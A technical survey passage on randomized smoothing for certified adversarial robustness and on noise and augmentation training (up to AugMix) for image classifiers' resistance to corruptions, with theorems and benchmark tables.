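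Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, study networks that answer from a single noisy pass, and prove limits on how far an attack can shift the distribution of their answers. Smoothing uses the same kind of network to build a different classifier, which returns the majority answer over many noisy copies of the input.

### The first guarantee

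The first proof came from research on privacy. Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation on a database so that changing one record can change the probability of any result only slightly. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They added noise to the input or to an early layer and averaged the network's scores over many draws of the noise.

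Suppose the noise is strong enough that no permitted perturbation can raise or lower an average score by more than a factor e^β plus a small amount γ. Let s_A be the average score of the top class and s_B that of the runner-up. The top class then keeps its lead under attack if

s_A > e^(2β) s_B + (1 + e^β)γ

The factor e^β appears twice because an attack can lower one score while raising the other. This approach gave the first certified defence for an ImageNet classifier, but its condition was stricter than necessary, so the smoothed classifier was always more robust than was proven.

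### The exact radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the best possible version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a 99% majority gives a radius of 1.16 and an 80% majority gives 0.42. With more classes, the radius is larger when the remaining votes are split among several classes. At the same σ, if the top class gets 60% of the votes, the radius is 0.38 when the runner-up gets 10% and 0.13 when it gets the full 40%.

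The two-class formula is the half-space formula with p_A in place of 1 − μ. It gives a distance within which g's answer cannot change, whereas for f it only estimated how far away the nearest error might be.

The proof looks for the worst f that is consistent with the vote. Take two classes, A and B, and fix a perturbation δ. We know that f answers A on a share p_A of the cloud around x, and we want the smallest share of A it could give on the cloud around x + δ. A hostile designer of f would put its A answers on points that are common in the first cloud but rare in the second. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it falls steadily in that direction. The designer should therefore answer A everywhere on the near side of a plane perpendicular to δ and B beyond it. (This is the Neyman–Pearson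 lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.)

To contain a share p_A of the first cloud, the plane has to stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre towards it by ‖δ‖ leaves A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The theorem guarantees that class A keeps more than half the vote under a perturbation δ as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, p_A is A's share of the vote on the original input, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal CDF. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and a perturbation of size 0.5, A still gets at least about 91% of the vote.

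This worst f could have produced the observed vote, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. The actual f may be much safer than this worst case. Suppose the input is a single number, σ = 1, and f answers B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. When the input is 0, A gets 54% of the vote, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. But A gets a larger share at every other input, so no perturbation changes the winner of the vote.

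### Why the base classifier has to train on noise

The theorem holds even if f was trained without noise, but the guarantee is then usually useless. With many pixels and a moderately large σ, noisy images differ greatly from clean ones, so an ordinary network may classify them badly, which makes g inaccurate too. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f with Gaussian noise at the same σ used in the vote.

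The usual training loss suits this purpose. Let F_y(x + ξ) be the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y on a noisy copy of the input x. Smoothing requires a high average of F_y over the noise, while noise training raises the average of log F_y. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of the logs can't exceed the log of the average, so training raises a lower bound on the log of the average F_y. When Cohen and colleagues trained at one noise level and voted at another, certified accuracy fell, and the drop seemed larger when the training noise was the weaker of the two.

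### Counting votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification algorithm works as follows:

1. Classify n₀ = 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify n = 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, with α = 0.001.
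4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies matter because a class chosen for winning a sample tends to look too popular in that same sample. The algorithm assigns every vote not guaranteed by the bound to a single rival class, which simplifies the statistics and can only shrink the radius. If 99% of the copies agree and σ = 0.5, allowing for sampling error reduces the radius of 1.16 by about 0.02 with 100,000 copies and by about 0.17 with 1,000. The guarantee is slightly weaker than a mathematical proof because up to 0.1% of runs may return a radius that is too large.

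Sampling also imposes a ceiling. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), so the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

At the bottom of the table, using ten times as much computing increases the certified distance by about half a σ, so certifying large distances requires a larger σ.

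A user who wants a prediction without a certified radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds in 2019. The model was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%, mostly ones it would have got wrong. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker's perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the model will then often abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of the theorem could certify a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead.

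### Certified accuracy since 2018

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Unlike adversarial accuracy, it can't fall when someone invents a better attack.

The early gains came from the tighter theorem and then from better training. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) searched during training for perturbations that fool the vote, and trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed images. The search maximizes −log of the average F_y over the noisy copies. An earlier attempt used the average of −log F_y, which gives too much weight to a few very bad copies. If F_y is 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another, the first loss is 0.69 and the second is 1.20, although the vote is evenly balanced. Ordinary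 adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates, because it prepares f for attacks on clean images rather than for voting on noisy copies.

Denoised smoothing instead avoids training the classifier on noise. A separate network removes the noise from each copy, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The theorem still applies, because the two networks together count as f. The first purpose-built denoisers reached only 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise of many strengths from pictures. The generator has a fixed schedule of noise levels, so they only had to pick the level that matches σ. Without modifying the generator or the classifier, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet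 pictures at the same radius.

They ran the denoiser only once per copy. Generators normally work in many small steps, but each step adds fresh noise, and the final pictures contain sharp details that the original lacked. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra denoising steps add variance. A sampler that adds no noise avoids this problem. On CIFAR-10 pictures with σ = 0.5, it raised a standard network's accuracy from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it ran the denoiser 35 times per copy.

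Varied noise was a large part of the success, and training on other noise levels helped even at the level tested. Carlini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 denoisers on different ranges of noise and measured a classifier's accuracy on the denoised images. When the test noise was σ = 0.5, accuracy was 16.2% with a denoiser trained only at 0.25, 60.1% with one trained only at 0.5, 68.1% with one trained at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

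Denoisers also make mistakes, and the classifier then sees pictures unlike its training data. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that leads the denoiser to produce especially misleading pictures, and fine-tuned the classifier on them. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for each method, at its best noise level for each radius:

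| | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.5 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues, 2018 | 16 | – | – | 2 | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 29 | 12 | 43 | 22 |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 56 | 37 | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 13.1 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 56 | 29 | 62.8 | 46.6 |

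The rows are not quite comparable. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier for the CIFAR-10 figures but not for ImageNet, and both classifiers had learned from extra data. The 2025 ImageNet figures come from only 100 images and have standard errors of up to five points, so the lead of 74% over 71.1% means little. The improvement at radius 3.0 is more convincing. In the same experiments, the unmodified method scored 13% at that radius, and fine-tuning on randomly chosen noise raised the score to 22%.

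These distances are also short. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker limited to an L2 distance of 1.0 can change ten pixel values by about a third of their range, or a thousand by about 3%.

### Choosing the noise level

A large σ raises the ceiling on the radius but hides more of the picture. The ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues show the cost, again in per cent:

| | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
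|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 29.5 |

Without noise or denoising, the classifier is 88.6% accurate on clean pictures. Papers usually report results using the best σ for each radius, but σ can't be chosen this way for a deployed system, because the size of the next attack is unknown.

One could choose σ separately for each picture, but an attacker might then change that choice as well as the vote. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the guarantee still holds if σ stays constant throughout the certified region. They use one smoothed model to choose σ and another to choose the class. The choice of σ is guaranteed not to change within the first model's certified radius, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

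On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned adaptive system certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 3.1% at radius 2.5. A fixed σ of 0.25 certified 57.0% and zero, and a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 32.2% and 2.2%. The ImageNet results are less favourable. A fixed σ of 0.5, without fine-tuning, beat the adaptive system at every radius tested up to 1.5 (52.4% against 48.0% at radius 1.0). At radius 2.0, the adaptive system certified 17.0%, while a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 24.0%. The adaptive system seems to be more of a compromise between noise levels than a way to avoid the trade-off.

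### Paying for the votes

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation pictures, with up to 100,000 copies each, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Using a denoiser means running a second large network for every vote, and choosing σ separately for each picture adds another round of voting. Sun and colleagues needed 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing on the same hardware.

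Besides using fewer copies for everyday predictions, engineers can try to avoid the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then uses that network's errors on a separate set of examples to set a safety margin. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also aims to reduce the number of samples. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation but have marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs rather than for each one. That may be enough for estimating a model's certified accuracy on a test set, but it gives less assurance to someone who depends on one particular prediction, especially if an attacker can choose which inputs the system receives.

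### L∞ budgets in high dimensions

Changing each of an input's d values by up to ε can change the input by up to ε√d in L2 distance, so a certified L2 radius of R covers L∞ changes of only up to R/√d. Cohen and colleagues also proved that an L2 ball is the largest region Gaussian smoothing can certify from the vote shares, so a better analysis of the same shares can't improve the R/√d limit.

For CIFAR-10, covering the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. The adaptive system of Sun and colleagues certifies 8.8% of images at radius 1.75. ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels have d = 150,528 input values, so covering a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.09. With σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.81.

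Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures also tolerate more noise. Suppose a picture has twice the width and height, and f begins by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. The averaging halves the noise, so σ can double without changing the vote, and the certified L2 radius doubles too. Since √d also doubles, the L∞ guarantee stays the same. Extra resolution therefore need not weaken the L∞ guarantee, but this argument doesn't show how to strengthen it. Other kinds of noise might suit L∞ better, and Sun and colleagues mention a 2024 method that splits the noise between two stages for this purpose.

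### Changes the budget leaves out

Brightening every value of an ImageNet picture by 0.02 is barely visible, but it is an L2 change of 7.8, much larger than any radius in the tables above. The certificate does not cover this change, a sticker on a road sign, or a photograph taken from another angle. The model may handle such changes well, but someone has to test that separately.

Smoothing can also protect against some other kinds of changes if the random alterations match them. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the guarantee to other kinds of randomness and applies it to attackers who change labels in the training data. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the method to inputs with both continuous and discrete parts. In both cases, the engineer still has to decide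 in advance what the attacker may change.

Even within the budget, the guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but a system in use has no labels, so it can report a large certified radius for a wrong answer.

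## Whether training on one kind of noise protects against other damage

Images given to a deployed model may be damaged by blur, snow, fog or heavy compression as well as noise. In a 2018 study, networks trained on one kind of noise were useless on another, but in a 2020 study, training on plain Gaussian noise improved accuracy on most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. These results seem to conflict, probably in large part because the severity of the damage differed, though nobody has tested every difference between the two studies separately.

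### Networks trained on single distortions

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well people and networks classify distorted pictures. They sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose a category. Ordinary networks of the time did worse than people on nearly all of the twelve distortions. Under strong noise, one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

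Geirhos and colleagues then trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each distortion. These networks beat people by a wide margin on the distortion they had trained on, so even badly damaged pictures evidently contain enough information for a standard network to recognise the object.

On other distortions, the specialised networks sometimes did slightly better than an ordinary network and sometimes worse. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, scored at chance on uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to each pixel. Training on uniform noise did not help against salt-and-pepper noise either, even though the two look much alike to a person.

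Training on pairs of distortions worked a little better. Networks trained with uniform noise in half their images and another distortion in the other half improved on both distortions, and on a few that weren't in their training. But these networks trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. A network trained only on uniform noise also improved with the longer training, so the extra passes may account for most of the gain.

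In their last experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on all the distortions in the study except uniform noise, and another on all except salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image they had trained on, but only 11 to 14% on the noise left out, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. They concluded that training on distortions may not be enough, since nobody can train on every possible one.

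### Gaussian noise on half of each batch

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new data. They added Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch, the group of images used for one training step, and left the other half clean.

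Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Three of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C are themselves noise, so the accuracy without them is more useful, and it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean photographs was almost unchanged, going from 76.1% to 75.9%, so the improvement didn't come from the classifier getting better in general.

The result depended on σ, and the best value was about 0.5, which is a lot of noise. Rusak and colleagues also tried drawing σ for each image from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses for its Gaussian noise. This did almost as well on the whole benchmark (49.2%) but reached only 45.2% when the noise corruptions were excluded, so closely matching the test noise helped mainly with noise.

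The gains were uneven, as the accuracy figures for some of the corruptions show (in per cent, averaged over five severities):

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 |
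| Low contrast | 39 | 39 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 |

Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. Training on one kind of noise more than doubled accuracy on another, although such transfer had failed in 2018.

### Learning the most harmful noise

Gaussian noise may not be the most useful noise to train on. In adversarial noise training, also from Rusak and colleagues, a second small network called a generator learns which noise confuses the classifier most. It starts from Gaussian random numbers and transforms them, and a scaling step gives every noise vector δ the same L2 length ε. The generator's parameters φ change to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier's parameters θ change to lower it:

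min over θ, max over φ of E[ℓ(θ; (x + δ, y))], with δ drawn from the generator's distribution and ‖δ‖ = ε

Ordinary adversarial training chooses a separate δ for each image. Here the generator controls only the distribution δ is drawn from. It treats every pixel independently, so it can change how often extreme values occur but can't arrange them into a pattern.

Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from saved earlier versions, so that the classifier stays robust to their noise too. Without the saved versions, ImageNet-C accuracy fell by about two points. The program also regularly replaces the generator with a freshly trained one, in case the old one is producing only one kind of noise.

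Rusak and colleagues measured the effect by scaling up each noise vector until the classifier made an error. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the median length needed was 39 with Gaussian noise and about 16 with learned noise. Training with Gaussian noise raised these medians to 75 and 32, and training with adversarial noise raised them to 137 and 95.

This large gain against noise carried over only slightly to other damage. Adversarial noise training reached 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C and 47.7% without the noise corruptions, compared with 49.4% and 47.1% for plain Gaussian noise. A generator that could link neighbouring pixels in three-by-three blocks produced noise that looked a bit like snow, and accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%. Combining this generator with pictures repainted in artistic styles gave the best result, 52.6% overall and 50.6% without the noise corruptions. On MNIST-C,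 a set of corrupted handwritten digits, plain and learned noise both raised accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%.

Rusak and colleagues also checked whether noise training had made the ImageNet models easier to attack. It had done the opposite, though they used tiny budgets (accuracy in per cent):

| | Clean images | L2 attack, ε = 0.12 | L∞ attack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
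| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial noise training | 75.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial training | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Noise training raised accuracy under attack by about 8 to 10 points with almost no loss on clean images. But the L∞ budget was about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255, and even at that budget the noise-trained models misclassified more than 70% of images. Adversarial training did far better under L∞ attack but lost about 15 points on clean images. It also lowered this network's accuracy on corrupted images, from 39.2% to 29.1% on ImageNet-C and from 45.8% to 5.8% in fog.

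### What may reconcile the two studies

Rusak and colleagues point to the severity of the distortions, which were much stronger in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. For salt-and-pepper noise, Geirhos and colleagues drew the share of destroyed pixels from eight levels between 0 and 95%, so the average training picture lost 44% of its pixels. They added uniform noise only after turning the picture grey and cutting its contrast to 30%, and the lower contrast made the noise 3.3 times as strong relative to the picture. A network tested on uniform noise therefore faced three changes at once. The network trained on all the other distortions had seen grey pictures and low contrast, but only one distortion at a time.

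Clean images in the batch may also matter. The 2018 networks that learned from one strong distortion trained on few or no clean images, which could have led them to rely on features peculiar to that distortion. But the networks that trained on all distortions except one also trained on ordinary colour images and still failed on the noise left out of their training, so a lack of clean images can't be the whole explanation.

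Pretraining probably helps, since Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained with noise from scratch than when they fine-tuned. They also compared their method with that of Ford and colleagues, who had trained a different network, InceptionV3, from scratch with noise of varying strength on every image. Ford and colleagues raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 38.8% to 42.7%, while Rusak and colleagues raised it from 41.6% to 49.5% by fine-tuning with half-clean batches at σ = 0.4. Nearly all of the difference between these gains comes from the noise corruptions. Averaged over the other twelve corruptions, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, so the training method seems to have mattered much less for blur and weather than for noise.

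The number of classes also differed (16 against 1,000), and the 16-class set had only about a fifth as many pictures. Fewer pictures should hurt performance, but coarser categories should make the task easier, so it isn't obvious whether these differences would improve or worsen the results overall.

A test on small pictures suggests that having few classes doesn't prevent transfer. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained on all the available corruptions but one, and tested on the missing one at the same severity. Accuracy was 90.2% on impulse noise, compared with 54.3% for an ordinary network, and 90.2% on low contrast, compared with 82.3%. The training data included noise similar to the missing kind, but this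 was also true in the 2018 study. Severity is therefore the most likely cause of the earlier failure, though the other possible causes may have contributed.

Gaussian noise rarely produces extreme values, but sensors and transmission lines sometimes produce sudden spikes. In *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023) trained networks on clean data together with data containing many such spikes. These networks did better on spiky test data than networks trained with Gaussian noise, and were generally no worse on clean data or data with Gaussian noise. Training on spiky noise can thus protect against Gaussian noise better than training on Gaussian noise protects against spikes. The datasets were small, though, including one with 100 recorded heartbeats for training and one with 90 hand movements.

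### Fine detail and broad shapes

Noise training helped with glass blur and JPEG compression but not with fog. Yin and colleagues explain this pattern using the Fourier transform, which represents any picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as edges and fur.

A network can learn to classify many images from their low or high frequencies alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on heavily filtered pictures. With only low frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but a model still classified more than 30% of them correctly. With only high frequencies left, the pictures were almost invisible to people, yet accuracy was above 50%. Nothing in ordinary training stops a network from relying on these faint details, even though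 slight damage can destroy them.

Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency, while natural pictures are much stronger at low frequencies. Noise therefore drowns out fine detail first. A simple linear filter shows how strong this effect is. If a wave varies across pictures with variance v, the best linear estimate of it from a noisy picture multiplies the noisy value by

v / (v + σ²)

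With σ = 0.1, the filter keeps 99% of a wave with variance 1, half of one with variance 0.01, and 9% of one with variance 0.001. A neural network is more complicated, but noise training similarly pushes it to rely on broad shapes and ignore fine detail.

The effect on a corruption then depends on which frequencies the corruption changes. To measure this, Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean picture X from the corrupted picture C(X), and calculated how much of the difference remained after a filter H that keeps only high frequencies:

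‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Noise and many kinds of blur score high on this measure. They damage fine detail, so they should do little harm to a network that ignores it. Fog and reduced contrast score low, and they alter the broad shapes that a noise-trained network depends on.

Yin and colleagues checked this by adding single waves of a fixed size to CIFAR-10 pictures. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. In another test, they simply put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies, which should have similar effects if the explanation is right. It did, as these CIFAR-10-C accuracies show (in per cent):

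| | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

Noise training and the filter both helped with glass blur and with shot noise, the grain that comes from detecting too few particles of light. Both hurt performance in fog and at low contrast.

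Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more than this table suggests. Yin and colleagues cite a result from Ford and colleagues in which it cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% on images with the most severe loss of contrast. The network that Yin and colleagues adversarially trained lost only about 5 points, but that is an average over five levels of severity.

The loss of accuracy in fog also varies between studies of noise training. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 57.2% to 47.4%, whereas Rusak and colleagues found a drop of only 2 points. Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean, which may have protected their network. But the network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise on every image lost almost nothing in fog either, so the reason for the difference remains unclear.

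### Noise with the frequencies of fog

If frequencies explained everything, training on low-frequency noise should protect against fog. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes each wave in a picture, then generated random noise with the same typical strength at every frequency. Training on this "fog noise" did make a network less sensitive to low-frequency waves. But it made the network worse in actual fog, at every severity (accuracy in per cent):

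| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore fine detail but not broad shapes, because natural pictures have most of their content at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that they matched only the typical strength of each wave. Two alterations with the same typical strengths can still look quite different, because their appearance also depends on how the waves fit together and how they relate to the picture.

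Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, had more success with a realistic low-frequency change. They fine-tuned a network on images with altered contrast from 100 ImageNet classes. The network also improved on fog, frost and brightness, and its error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise and blur instead gave a larger overall gain on corruptions but raised the clean error to 13.2%.

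Since the two kinds of training had different weaknesses, Saikia and colleagues averaged the predictions of one network of each kind. On the full ImageNet, this mixed pair had a mean corruption error of 47.9% relative to AlexNet and an error of 22.7% on clean images. A pair of networks trained the same way had errors of 51.9% and 24.0%, respectively. The mixed pair also did better on real photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, with an average error of 14.5% against 16.2%.

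### Later tests of the frequency account

Tests on more models support only a weaker version of this account. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) found that CIFAR-10 networks did better on shifted data when the alterations in training had frequencies close to those of the shift. But over a wider range of models, no single measurement explained accuracy on shifted data consistently, or even well. The steepness of a model's outputs, which training with small noise penalises in Bishop's theory, rarely predicted that accuracy well.

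A model's reliance on low frequencies is also a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. They measured how well each model recognised pictures that contained only low or only high frequencies. Across all the models, good low-frequency recognition went with resistance to attack but had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on corrupted pictures. When they left out adversarially trained models, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted pictures was moderate. Some ability to use high frequencies went with better accuracy on both clean and corrupted pictures, though the benefit soon levelled off.

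Two methods pushed networks towards low frequencies without using noise, but neither gave the protection against noise that the account might suggest. The method in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) helped with blur on CIFAR-10-C but lowered accuracy on four kinds of noise by an average of 1.9 points. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports that a penalty on large weights made a network rely more on low frequencies and cope better with low resolution, but worse with Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise also damages low frequencies, so a network that relies on them may still be unprepared for noise if it has never seen any. Training on noise seems to provide some protection that a preference for broad shapes doesn't.

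Transfer from one kind of noise to another has held up better. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a newer type of image model that learns its features without labels. Adding Gaussian noise to patches of its training pictures raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7% and under impulse noise (black and white specks) from 17.3% to 44.9%. Rusak and colleagues also found that training with Gaussian noise helped with impulse noise.

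### Corruptions and models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models that answer questions about pictures often stay accurate despite noise and compression, but other kinds of damage still reduce their accuracy considerably. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on 133 corrupted versions of two sets of questions. On the set that depends more on the picture, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, and the most harmful resizing artefacts reduced it by up to 34.

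A frequency-based explanation doesn't fully account for these results. Noise and glass blur both damage fine detail, but mild glass blur did more harm than most of the severe corruptions, and sometimes more than stronger glass blur. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because the models process images in small square patches. Noise and darkening leave the arrangement inside a patch intact, whereas glass blur and resizing disturb it. They haven't tested this directly. The effect of noise also varied between models, with severe shot noise lowering the Gemma model's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by about 5.

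Small losses on such tests can be misleading, because a model can sometimes answer without using the picture. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures, accuracy fell by 46.7 points on one set of questions but by only 11.9 on the other. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly criticizes broad benchmarks, in which many answers hardly change whatever happens to the picture. A model can also score too low on clean pictures for a test to measure the effect of corruption. In *BRUCE* (2026), a test with science questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got none of the questions in one chemistry set right even with clean pictures, so corruption couldn't lower its score.

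Saxena and colleagues recommend training each family of models on resized, stretched, flipped and blurred pictures chosen to address its weaknesses, instead of relying on generic noise.

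## Training on mixtures of many image transformations

Noise training helps most with damage that resembles noise, so since 2019 researchers have also trained networks on random mixtures of many simple image alterations. The best mixtures reduce errors on ImageNet-C more than noise training does, but about two-fifths of the gain disappears on corruptions chosen to look different from those in the benchmark.

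### Why variety might help

If the alteration is different every time, a network can't rely on features that work for only one distortion, so it is more likely to learn features that survive them all. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that training on a handful of alterations isn't enough to achieve this.

Blending altered copies of a picture also produces effects that are not on the list of operations. For example, several shifted copies laid over one another look like a blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on such blends, using one type of operation for each network. None of the networks trained on motion blur, but those trained on geometric changes, such as sideways shifts, did much better on it than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did not.

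### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, turned this kind of blending into a training method. It uses nine simple operations. Five are geometric (rotation, plus shearing and shifting in two directions), and four change colours or brightness, for instance by reducing the number of brightness levels. For each training image x, the program does the following:

1. Build three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations at random strengths, and apply each chain to x.
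2. Draw three random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that sum to 1, and blend the results c₁(x), c₂(x) and c₃(x) into x′ = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x).
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend with the original to get mx + (1 − m)x′.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered version.

A long chain of operations can quickly make a picture unrecognisable. Mixing the results of several short chains, and then mixing in the original picture, adds variety while keeping the object recognisable.

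The program then penalises disagreement between versions. Let p₀ be the network's class probabilities for the original and p₁ and p₂ those for the altered versions. The loss is

ℓ(p₀, y) + λ JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed from the average prediction M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)/3:

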